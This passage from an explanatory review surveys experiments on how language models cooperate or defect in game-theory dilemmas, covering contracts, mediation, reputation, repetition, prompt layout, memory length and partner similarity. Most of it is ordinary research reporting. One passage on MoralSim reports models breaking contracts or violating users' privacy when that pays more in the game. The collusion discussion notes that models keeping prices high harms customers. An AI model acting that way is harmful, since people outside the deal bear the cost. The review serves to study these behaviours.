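| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The top four chat models contributed more than any reasoning model, and Llama matched the human average of 18.3. The chat models' contributions generally rose or stayed high. Contributions by o1-mini collapsed, o3-mini at low and medium effort stayed near a fixed amount, and the other two reasoning entries swung between giving and keeping.

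The results for o3-mini complicate the claim that reasoning causes defection. It is the only model in the table that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested at several levels of reasoning, and it contributed more as the level rose. That trend is uncertain because the high-effort figure comes from a single run, and the o1-preview figure does too. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of other features of the company's models.

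High-effort o3-mini earned less than 40 tokens a round, although its contribution rate alone would make the group look fairly successful. Contributing 12.6 tokens each should have raised the average payoff to about 47.5, because every token put into the pot becomes 1.6. Punishment accounts for the missing 10.6 tokens. Each token spent on punishment takes away three more, for a total loss of four, so the players must have spent about 2.6 tokens each on punishment per round.

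The other models mostly used rewards. People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, while in all nine entries in the table, the models rewarded more often than they punished. A reward moves a token from one player to another without adding to the group's total. Groups of Llama or GPT-4o contained no free-riders, so their success doesn't show that they could have dealt with one.

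GPT-4o also behaved differently here than in Li and Shirado's first experiment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked for written reasons with every decision, and GPT-4o still always contributed more than 5 tokens. Writing out its reasons therefore wasn't enough to make it free-ride. The prospect of further rounds and sanctions may have given it a reason to contribute that a one-shot game doesn't provide.

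### When the recent models all defect

*CoopEval*, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, challenges the idea that reasoning is what separates defectors from cooperators. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), GPT-4o and a later version of Qwen3-30B on four one-shot dilemmas, including the three-player public goods game described in the first section. Its prisoner's dilemma used Li and Shirado's payoffs divided by 100.

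In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise, the lower-priced seller earns its own price plus 2, and the higher-priced seller earns the lower price minus 2. If both choose 5, each earns 5, but a seller who drops to 4 while the other stays at 5 earns 6. For the same reason, a seller gains by dropping to 3 when both charge 4, and to 2 when both charge 3.

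In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while a second player decides whether to share the returns. If the investor invests and the second player shares, each earns 10. If the investor invests and the second player keeps everything, the investor earns 0 and the second player earns 20. The second player does better by keeping the returns whatever the investor does, so an investor who realises this won't invest, which leaves each player with 4.

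All the recent models defected in these games, most often every time, whether or not they were reasoning models. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and it still kept its endowment in about 80 per cent of public goods games. A model therefore doesn't need to reason in order to defect. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models, so that even models that answer immediately have learned to defect.

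But every prompt included the instruction "Your objective is to maximize your total points received in the game". Defecting maximizes points in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so a model that defects is also following its instructions. The result is therefore good evidence that the models could identify the selfish move, but poor evidence of what they would do without a stated goal. In Cobben and colleagues' stories, which had no numerical payoffs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in about 83 per cent of its choices.

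The instruction may also explain why GPT-4o cooperated in 95 per cent of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas but in only about half of Tewolde and colleagues'. Another possible reason is that Tewolde and colleagues told GPT-4o and Qwen to think step by step. Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off was the only entry that answered without writing any reasoning, so the claim that models defect even without reasoning rests mainly on one model. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), however, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout almost always cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when they didn't reason.

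### Why the same models cooperate when the game repeats

When Tewolde and colleagues had the models play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the same instruction to maximise their points, the average payoff rose to 1.77, close to the 2 points of full cooperation. The models were told that each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another. With these payoffs, a 50 per cent chance is enough to sustain cooperation between players who use grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then always defecting. A player that cares only about its own points should therefore defect in a single game but cooperate in a repeated one with a partner who will retaliate. A second model classified the players' written reasons and found that they most often appealed to the player's own payoff and to equilibrium.

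This helps to explain why some recent models cooperated more than 70 per cent of the time in Affonso's repeated games, and why reasoning matters less there. In those games, switching on extended thinking lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate by only half a percentage point and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by two.

De Melo and colleagues found no general decline in cooperation between generations either. The older, non-reasoning Claude 3.5 cooperated 56.8 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6, while GPT-4o, at 42.9 per cent, cooperated much less often than GPT-5.2. In a harmony game, where cooperating earns more whatever the partner does, the newer models almost always cooperated, while the older models did so less reliably. Reasoning seems to have made the models better at finding the move that earns more, which in some games is cooperation.

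Self-interest doesn't explain all cooperation. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated in a known final round, when cooperating could no longer increase its payoff.

### Four changes to the rules

If models follow their incentives, changing the incentives should change their behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues tested four such changes, which they call cooperation mechanisms. Each leaves players all the actions they had in the original game and adds no points from outside. Letting players talk beforehand doesn't qualify, because defecting would still earn more points whatever they said.

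Under **repetition**, the same players meet again and see what everyone did in the last three rounds. The prompt gives an 80 per cent chance of another round, but the software always runs fifteen rounds and weights each one by the chance that the game would have lasted that long. This removes the effect of games that happen to be very short or very long.

Under the **reputation** rule, players get a new random partner each round and see that partner's recent record. In the simple version, the record shows what the partner and its opponents did in recent games. The fuller version adds the records of those opponents, then of their opponents, and so on, so a player can check whether a past defection was unprovoked or a response to someone who deserved it.

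**Mediation.** A mediator is a program that moves on behalf of any player who delegates to it. Each model proposes a mediator by stating which action the mediator would take for each possible number of delegating players. The models then vote for all the proposals they approve of, and the one with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. Finally, each model either delegates to the winning mediator or chooses its own move.

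A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. The payoffs become:

| | Other delegates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You delegate** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **You defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player also delegates. A mediator that cooperated even when only one player delegated would let the other player exploit them.

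**Contracts.** A contract attaches a payment to each action. A player who takes that action either pays the others or receives money from them. The models propose contracts and vote as before, but the winning contract takes effect only if every player signs it. Suppose a contract makes anyone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma pay the other player 2 points:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
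|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **You defect** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation now earns 2 and defection earns 1, whatever the other player does, so a player who has signed doesn't need to trust the other player or predict their choice.

### The theorem

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation between selfish players. Their theorem applies to any one-shot game with a Nash equilibrium s* and another outcome a that every player prefers to s*. In the prisoner's dilemma, s* is mutual defection and a is mutual cooperation. Under mediation or contracts, the players can earn the payoffs of a in a subgame perfect equilibrium. The same is true under repetition or the fuller version of reputation if the continuation probability is high enough.

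A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that are best responses to each other from every point the game could reach, including points reached only after a mistake. This rules out empty threats, which a player would not want to carry out when the time came.

For each mechanism, the proof uses a version of grim trigger in which players play a and return to s* if anyone deviates. Under repetition, a deviation brings one gain and then a loss in every later round, as in the first section. At the experiment's δ of 0.8, a defector in this prisoner's dilemma gains 1 point and loses an expected 4.

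Under reputation, every player starts with a good label and becomes bad by deviating from a when all its co-players are good. Players return to s* whenever someone in the match is bad. Punishing a bad player by defecting doesn't change the punisher's own label. The proof requires the fuller records because a player needs to know whether its partner's earlier opponents were good to apply these labels correctly.

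For mediation, every player proposes a mediator that plays a if everyone delegates and s* otherwise, votes only for that mediator, and delegates to it. For contracts, the players agree on payments to cooperators large enough that playing a is the best choice whatever the others do. If the players fail to adopt the right mediator or contract, they play s*, so nobody can gain by voting for something else.

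The experiments meet the conditions for a slightly weaker result, because models see only three rounds of history and the simple version of reputation omits the records of past opponents. In these cases, Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, which allows threats that a player might not want to carry out. If d is the difference between a player's payoffs from a and from s*, three rounds of punishment at δ = 0.8 reduce a deviator's payoff by 0.8d + 0.64d + 0.512d, or about 1.95d. In all four games, this loss exceeds the possible gain from deviating. The margin is smallest for the second player in the trust game, who gains 10 points by keeping the returns and then loses 11.7.

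Defecting throughout and rejecting every contract is still an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a group will reach the good equilibrium, and researchers have to run experiments to find out whether it does.

### How well the rules worked

Tewolde and colleagues matched the models in every combination and measured average payoffs on a scale from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates. The last column gives their averages over the four games. The other columns show their separate results on the same scale.

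| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, simple records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

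The averages combine very different results from individual games. Repetition worked almost as well as mediation and contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, and slightly better in the trust game. It worked much less well in the public goods game, where a player can't punish one free-rider without also hurting the other contributor. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen also often defected in the first round, which gave their partners a reason to retaliate.

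Contracts performed well in the public goods game because one sound proposal is enough for the whole group, and 94 per cent of the contracts proposed there would have made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did. Mediation lost points because GPT-4o and Qwen didn't consistently delegate to the winning mediator, even when delegating would have served them better.

Some players can lose out even when the average payoff is high. In public goods games with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point that players earn when nobody gives, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that players earn when everyone cooperates fully. These figures varied widely between repetitions, but payments between players can enrich one at another's expense. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts.

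The scale also measures only the players' welfare. In the traveler's dilemma, the "cooperative" outcome is two sellers keeping their prices high, which benefits them at their customers' expense. Tewolde and colleagues warn about this kind of collusion.

### What happens when successful models spread

In the mixed population, some models cooperated badly or let others exploit them. Tewolde and colleagues therefore calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned most. They used replicator dynamics, a model of a population in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. Each of the six models starts with an equal share. If model i has share xᵢ and average payoff fᵢ, its next share is

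xᵢ exp(0.1fᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ exp(0.1fⱼ).

Payoffs depend on how common each opponent is, so they change with the shares. After 1,000 steps, average welfare had moved as follows:

| Rule | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A simplified prisoner's dilemma shows why the direction differs. Suppose a share x of the population cooperates and the rest defect. Without a mechanism, cooperators average 2x and defectors average 3x + (1 − x), or 1 + 2x. Defectors are always 1 point ahead, so cooperators disappear, and defectors lose the points they earned by exploiting them. In the experiment, GPT-4o was exploited the most, averaging −0.13 on the welfare scale.

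If the game repeats with δ = 0.8 and tit-for-tat players replace the cooperators, two tit-for-tat players who meet earn 2 each per round. When one meets a defector, it loses the first round and defects from then on, so its weighted average is 0.8 and the defector's is 1.4. Tit-for-tat players average 0.8 + 1.2x overall, and defectors average 1 + 0.4x. Tit-for-tat spreads if it starts with more than a quarter of the population and dies out if it starts with less.

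Mediation doesn't need this critical mass. With the good mediator described above, players who delegate average 1 + x, while defectors earn 1 from everyone, so even a few delegators do better than the defectors around them. The same holds for players who sign a good contract and defect against anyone who refuses to sign.

The 0.99 for repetition may depend on the starting population, which included several models that could sustain cooperation. A population with more defectors might have moved the other way. The calculation changes only how common each of the six models is, without retraining any of them, and it uses payoffs from three runs of each pairing. Selection can produce different results in other populations and games.

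### Why reputation did worst

Tewolde and colleagues didn't apply replicator dynamics to reputation, because partners change every round and there is no separate payoff for each pair of models. In the original population, reputation raised welfare far less than repetition did, although the theorem supports both. By contrast, people in an earlier experiment gave somewhat more when they did not depend on direct reciprocity.

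Part of the problem arose in the first round, before any model had a reputation. In that round, the models other than Gemini free-rode in the public goods game and undercut each other in the traveler's dilemma between 50 and 100 per cent of the time. Their next partners saw these defections. Models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in its previous round, which put defections on their own records too.

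A quarrel between fixed partners stays between them, but it can spread through the population when players change partners. Suppose A defects against B without cause, and B punishes A by defecting at their next meeting. C later meets B and sees that B recently defected. Under the rule in the proof, C should recognise that the punishment was justified and cooperate. If C looks only at whether B defected, C punishes B and gets a bad record too.

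The models don't seem to have followed the rule in the proof. Under the reputation mechanism, they cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. In their written reasons, they cited uncertainty about others' intentions in 58 per cent of cases but did not mention reciprocity. A good record therefore brought little benefit, so the models had no incentive to earn one.

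Welfare was lower with the fuller records, even though they should have helped models tell punishment from aggression. The fuller records nest one player's history inside another's, which makes the prompt much longer. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories poorly and cite *The Memory Curse* in support. In the prisoner's dilemma, shortening the history from three rounds to two raised the average payoff from 1.36 to 1.54 with fuller records and from 1.41 to 1.49 with simple ones. But lengthening it to four rounds did no further harm, so the evidence for this explanation is limited.

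A higher chance of future rounds didn't help either. With simple records, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.41 and then to 1.32 as the continuation probability rose from 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.9. With fuller records, the payoff showed no steady trend. In theory, a longer future gives players more reason to protect their reputations, but they may have little reputation left to protect if most records are already bad.

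Results from a stag hunt suggest that the models could play well with changing partners when they had no temptation to defect. Full cooperation earns 5 points, and the average rose from 3.67 without a mechanism to 4.96 with simple records and 4.89 with fuller ones, both higher than under any other rule. In a stag hunt, a player who expects its partner to cooperate does best by cooperating too. In the other dilemmas, a reputation system has to leave defectors worse off, which requires models to punish the right players and trust the punishers.

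## How far do wording, memory and knowledge of the partner change the choice?

Contracts and mediators work by changing what a selfish player should do. But experimenters also make many choices that don't affect the payoffs, such as how to lay out the instructions, how much of the past to show and what to tell a model about its partner. If these choices greatly change how much models cooperate, then part of any model's score is due to the prompt.

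### The same instructions in a different layout

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, audited a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They gave each model a persona prompt telling it to maximise its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns in the opponent's play and stay competitive. They presented this persona as a short paragraph, a bulleted list or a two-column table, and ran each version 30 times. The table below shows how much the cooperation rate changed in self-play, in percentage points.

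| Model | Paragraph to bullets | Paragraph to table | Bullets to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the paragraph and 23.0 per cent with the bullets. Layout alone seems to matter a great deal for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The wording also differs slightly, since the bullets give "Stay strategic and competitive" its own line, which may sound more aggressive than the paragraph's mention of staying competitive at the end of a sentence. But the table contains the same line as the bullets, and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost as much with the table as with the paragraph. The scoring could exaggerate the effect of layout, because the software recorded a defection if it couldn't read a model's answer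 after one retry. A layout that produced more garbled answers would therefore make a model look less cooperative.

Switching from a paragraph to bullets changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation by more than the 70 points that separated the most and least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models. Affonso's prompts contained no such persona, so the layout effect may have been smaller there, but the comparison is a good reason not to rank models across studies that used different prompts.

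The effect also depends on the partner. Ye and colleagues ran the same prompts against four scripted partners: tit-for-tat, a random player, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Changing the prompt from a paragraph to bullets moved GPT-5.2's cooperation up or down by an average of 27 points against these partners, compared with 75 in self-play. One would expect this gap if copies of the model retaliate against each other, because a small rise in defection by one would provoke more by the other.

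Changing the prompt from a paragraph to a table had the opposite pattern. It shifted GPT-5.2's results by an average of 59 points against the scripted partners but by only one point in self-play. Two copies that both open with cooperation seldom see a defection, so self-play reveals little about how they would respond to one. Testing these two prompts only in self-play would have made them look interchangeable.

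### Describing the game differently

The audit also varied the description of the game. The standard version called it a prisoner's dilemma with the options "Cooperate" and "Defect". A moral version offered a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. A third version described cooperation as "safer but vulnerable" and defection as riskier. This is misleading because a defector always earns at least 1 point and a cooperator may earn nothing.

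These descriptions had much smaller effects than the persona's layout. The moral wording raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points but changed Claude Haiku 4.5's by less than one point and DeepSeek's by about two. Gemini's rate fell by 9 points, which could be chance. The risk wording lowered DeepSeek's cooperation by 6.7 points and raised Claude's by 3.3.

The moral wording raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, so the rate under the standard wording can't have been higher than about 81 per cent. Yet GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time in the layout experiment with the same paragraph persona. Some other part of the prompt must have differed between the two experiments and changed cooperation by at least 17 points, nearly as much as the moral wording did.

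The story around a game can also make the most profitable move unethical. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann et al., 2025) introduces MoralSim, a set of repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games in which that move is, for example, breaking a contract or violating users' privacy. No model consistently behaved morally. GPT-4o mini had the highest morality score, and DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B had the lowest. More capable models were not generally more ethical.

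Models behaved worse in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, and worse when their opponent behaved badly. Their choices also depended on whether their survival in the game was at stake. The response to bad opponents looks like the reciprocity seen in abstract games, but it is harder to defend here, because a firm that violates its users' privacy after a rival does so harms people who did nothing wrong. Retaliation in an abstract game at least punishes the defector.

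### Telling a model what it cares about

Experimenters can also tell a model how much weight to give the other player. Saponara and colleagues did this with social value orientation in a six-step centipede game. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass, and the player who takes it keeps three-quarters. The first player can take 30 at once, or pass and let the second player take 60. If both players pass to the end, they receive nothing in one version and 140 each in the other. A selfish player who reasons backwards from the last step takes the pot immediately in both versions, because the last player earns more by taking 180 than by passing.

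The researchers measured orientation as an angle, where 0 degrees means a person cares only about their own points and 45 degrees means they weigh both players' points equally. Each prompt listed a real participant's choices in the orientation task, gave the resulting angle with a label such as "prosocial", and told the model to act accordingly. The published regression pools all eight models and can be used to calculate the chance of taking the pot at each step for two angles common among participants, 8 degrees (individualist) and 37 degrees (prosocial).

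| Step | Equal split at the end: individualist | Equal split: prosocial | Nothing at the end: individualist | Nothing: prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 12% | 28% | 14% |
| 2 | 52% | 24% | 55% | 36% |
| 3 | 70% | 35% | 74% | 50% |
| 4 | 54% | 39% | 64% | 58% |
| 5 | 75% | 44% | 85% | 76% |
| 6 | 54% | 33% | 90% | 93% |

The differences at single steps are moderate, but they compound. If players followed these rates throughout, two individualists would reach the equal split in about 0.6 per cent of games and two prosocial players in about 10 per cent. The one reversal, at the last step of the version that ends with nothing, makes sense because taking the pot there leaves the other player with 60 points instead of none.

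The models followed these instructions, much as o3 did in the coin dilemma when told to collect only its own coins. That doesn't show that they understood the game. Saponara and colleagues gave them the comprehension test from the original human experiment, which asks how many points a player receives after a given sequence of moves. Most models passed more than 97 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B passed less than 23 per cent. The two GPT models almost always failed a question about what the second player gets if the first takes the pot at step three, even though the answer, 30, is in the instructions.

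GPT-5.4 Mini nevertheless came closer than any other model to the human results in the game with the equal split. A model can therefore match how often people take the pot even if it can't work out what taking it pays. GPT-5.4 Mini may have responded mainly to words like "prosocial". All eight models also had to answer without reasoning first, which probably made the test harder. In the version that ends with nothing, six of the eight models, even after conditioning, resembled the participants less closely than a player who tossed a coin at each step would have.

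### More memory, less cooperation

Reciprocity requires some memory, and it would be natural to assume that more memory helps. *The Memory Curse* tested this by letting seven open-weight models see between 0 and 80 past rounds. Copies of each model played the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and the trust game for up to 500 rounds. The prompt asked them to aim for long-term reward and gave a 99 per cent chance of another round. These are the average cooperation rates for the seven models:

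| Game | No history | Last 2 rounds | Last 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 43% | 98% | 87% |
| Public goods | 14% | 78% | 51% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 31% | 74% | 39% |
| Trust game | 4% | 58% | 23% |

Models cooperated more when they saw two past rounds instead of none, by an average of 54 percentage points, but seeing 80 rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by an average of 27 points. Every model cooperated less with the longer history in at least one game, though the size of the drop varied sharply. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 75 to 4 per cent in the public goods game but cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma with either history. Llama 3.3 70B held steady in three games and fell from 51 to 7 per cent in the trust game.

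The paper classifies 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as "cursed", but the label covers very different cases. It includes Mistral-7B in the trust game, where the cooperation rate fell only from 37.8 to 34.8 per cent. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed above 90 per cent whenever the model could see at least two rounds.

In the researchers' explanation, a stray defection provokes retaliation. A model that sees only two rounds soon loses the record of these defections, which has the same effect as forgiving them. A model that sees 80 rounds keeps each defection in its prompt for 80 rounds and, because it was trained to continue text, tends to continue the pattern. The models' written reasons partly fit this account. As histories grew longer, the models used fewer words about trust and mutual benefit, while words about betrayal and risk stayed about as frequent. But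 this could be a result of the breakdown in cooperation, because players stuck in mutual defection have little cooperation to write about.

Experiments that paired agents with different memory lengths give better evidence. When a copy of Llama 4 Scout with a two-round memory played the trust game with a copy that had an 80-round memory, the copy with the longer memory cooperated 28 points less. Both had the same game history, so the difference must come from memory length.

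The researchers also separated the effect of the history's length from that of its content. In the trust game, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so a long prompt is not enough to cause the collapse. However, the invented records also made the partner look trustworthy, and any player that reciprocates would respond to that. Replacing the old rounds with neutral text of the same length would have been a cleaner test of whether length contributes to the collapse.

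Models often cooperated more when asked for a decision without written reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the trust game without it, even with 80 rounds visible, but in only 6.9 per cent of rounds when it reasoned first. The paper uses this example because the trust game showed the widest gap for that model. Other cases showed the opposite effect. In the same game, Gemma 3 12B earned about 6.3 points a round with reasoning and 4.1 without, barely more than the 4 points players get when nobody invests.

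The paper also tested a possible remedy. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning from the public goods game, which they had selected for attention to the long term. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate changed as follows:

| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Public goods | 50% | 100% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 17% | 96% |
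| Trust game | 35% | 100% |

The model also improved on three games outside the training data that label their moves differently, so it hadn't simply memorised the name of the cooperative move. But 98 per cent of the selected examples ended in cooperation. The model may have learned to look ahead, as the researchers propose, or it may have learned to cooperate whatever happens. Testing it against a partner that always defects would show which of the two it learned.

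### A partner who thinks alike

Even in a one-shot game, where players have no shared history, a model may know something about its partner. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tells each player that the other's decision-making is a certain percentage similar to its own. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

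Similarity matters if a player's own choice is evidence of what the partner will choose. Suppose the partner makes the same choice with probability b and otherwise defects. Cooperating then gives the player 2b points on average, while defecting gives 1 point, because the partner defects either way. Cooperation is therefore better when b is above one half, even for a player who cares only about its own points. With an exact copy, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation gives each player twice as many points.

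Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome, which here is cooperation. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. It recommends defection, because neither player's choice affects the other's and defecting earns one point more whatever the other does. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned causally. When told that its partner was completely similar, it concluded that both would recognise defection as the dominant move and choose it.

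The six models that always cooperated with a completely similar partner did roughly what the evidential calculation recommends. They always defected at zero similarity and switched to full cooperation at some point between 60 and 80 per cent. In their written reasons, they mostly cited their own payoff and seldom the pair's total, so this cooperation is weak evidence of concern for the partner. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity and not at all above it, which neither theory explains.

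The models were less consistent in the three-player public goods game. If each partner follows a player's decision with probability b, giving earns an expected 0.5 + b and keeping earns 1, so giving is again the better choice when b is above one half. Yet of the five models tested in this game, only Gemini 3 Flash gave at high rates when similarity was above 60 per cent. The paper suggests this is because both partners follow only a quarter of the time at 50 per cent similarity. A model that reasoned this way would be too pessimistic, because each partner's contribution is worth half a unit to the giver even if the other partner keeps.

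For most of the models, it also made little difference whether the similarity score meant anything. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as the score rose when the prompt said it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly disregarded such scores, but when the score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. Presenting the same information as a percentage of difference also affected cooperation. Claude then always defected, and Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero.

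The researchers then calculated real scores from the models' answers to existing tests and let the models play. When the scores were based on a personality test or on moral dilemmas, they were high, and the players averaged about 1.7 points, most of the way from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. When they were based on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, they were low, and the players averaged 1.02 points. The same models cooperated or defected depending on which test the experimenter picked, although none of these tests measures how a model plays the prisoner's dilemma.

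### Keeping a partner or changing partners

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* compares five language models with human players, who cooperated about half as often with changing partners as with a fixed one. None of the models showed a similar drop. Gemma's cooperation fell the most, by 5 points, while Phi and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more when partners changed.

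This is poor evidence about current systems, because all five models are small and several generations old. The design also changed the players' access to history along with the partner. Both players could see the full history with a fixed partner, but with changing partners the model under test could not see its opponent's past play, and the opponent had no memory at all. Phi's increase in cooperation could therefore come from the missing history, and *The Memory Curse* makes it plausible that cooperation would rise when past defections are hidden. The prompt also asked the models to behave like a human with limited ability to calculate, and then to choose only to maximise their points.

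### Which influence is largest?

The table ranks the influences by the average change in percentage points, ignoring direction. For the three changes from the presentation audit, it uses each model's largest difference between any two versions. The experiments used different models and games, so only large differences between their results mean much.

| Influence | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|
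| Partner described as 100% similar, not 0% | At least 67 | 0 to 100 |
| Two past rounds visible, not none | 54 | 4 to 97 |
| Layout of the persona | 49 | 8 to 78 |
| 80 past rounds visible, not two | 27 | 0 to 85 |
| Prosocial orientation, not individualist (chance of passing at each step) | 18 | 2 to 35 |
| Description of the game | 10 | 3 to 19 |
| Layout of the history | 6 | 1 to 14 |

This ranking excludes MoralSim because its morality scores are on a different scale. It also excludes the comparison of fixed and changing partners because that comparison's design combined several influences.

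The order doesn't follow strategic importance. A reciprocator needs to see what its partner did, and there is a reasonable argument for responding to similarity, but not for responding to bullet points. Yet the persona's layout ranks above a fortyfold increase in visible history. The order also varies between models, even within the audit, which tested its three changes on the same models in the same game. DeepSeek responded slightly more to the description of the game than to the persona's layout. Gemini's rate moved more with the layout of the history than with the description of the game, though neither change was statistically significant.

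## Do models respond to incentives or follow a fixed habit?

A change of layout can alter how often a model cooperates even when the payoffs stay the same. Self-play is a poor way to test whether models also change their play when the payoffs change. Suppose a group made up of copies of one model needs to raise a sum that is worth raising. Every copy will pay its share if the model weighs that cost against the risk of failure, but also if it simply divides any target equally among the players. An experimenter can tell these two kinds of behavior apart only by changing the stakes until paying is no longer worthwhile.

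In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) did this with five models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. They used a collective-risk dilemma, a game other researchers devised in 2008 to study how groups of people try to prevent dangerous climate change.

### When is the target worth meeting?

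Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, then sees what everyone paid. The group's target is 120 units. If the group meets the target, the players keep their remaining units. If it falls short, they all lose their remaining units with probability p and otherwise keep them. Players never get their payments back.

If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, which is worth 40(1 − p) on average. Meeting the target is therefore better when

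20 > 40(1 − p), or p > 1/2.

A player whose five partners pay 20 each faces the same comparison, because the pool will hold 100 units without its share. The equal split is therefore a Nash equilibrium when p is above 1/2. When p is below 1/2, no equilibrium meets the target, because a player would rather pay nothing than pay more than 40p, and six payments of at most 40p add up to less than 120. Everyone paying nothing is also an equilibrium whenever p is below 1, since one player can supply at most a third of the target. Above 1/2, the game is thus similar to a stag hunt, in that players need to trust each other to reach the better equilibrium but not the worse one.

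This calculation assumes that players care only about their average payoff. A cautious player might prefer a guaranteed 20 units to a nine-in-ten chance of 40, and so pay its share even when p is 0.1. Paying when the risk is low is therefore weak evidence that a model follows a fixed habit.

Huynh and colleagues added two tests in which neither caution nor concern for the other players can justify paying. In the first, p is zero, so the players keep their savings whether or not they meet the target, and a payment costs the payer and helps nobody. The same is true in the second, where the outcome is already settled, either because the pool holds 120 units or because it could not reach 120 even if everyone paid the maximum in every remaining round.

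### What the five models did

Each model played ten games against copies of itself at each of eleven risk levels. The table gives the average number of units each player paid, followed by results for all risk levels combined. Payoffs are averaged over the lottery.

| Model | Paid at p = 0 | Paid at p = 0.1 | Paid at p = 0.9 | Groups meeting target | Payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | | 25.5 |
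| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 5.0 |

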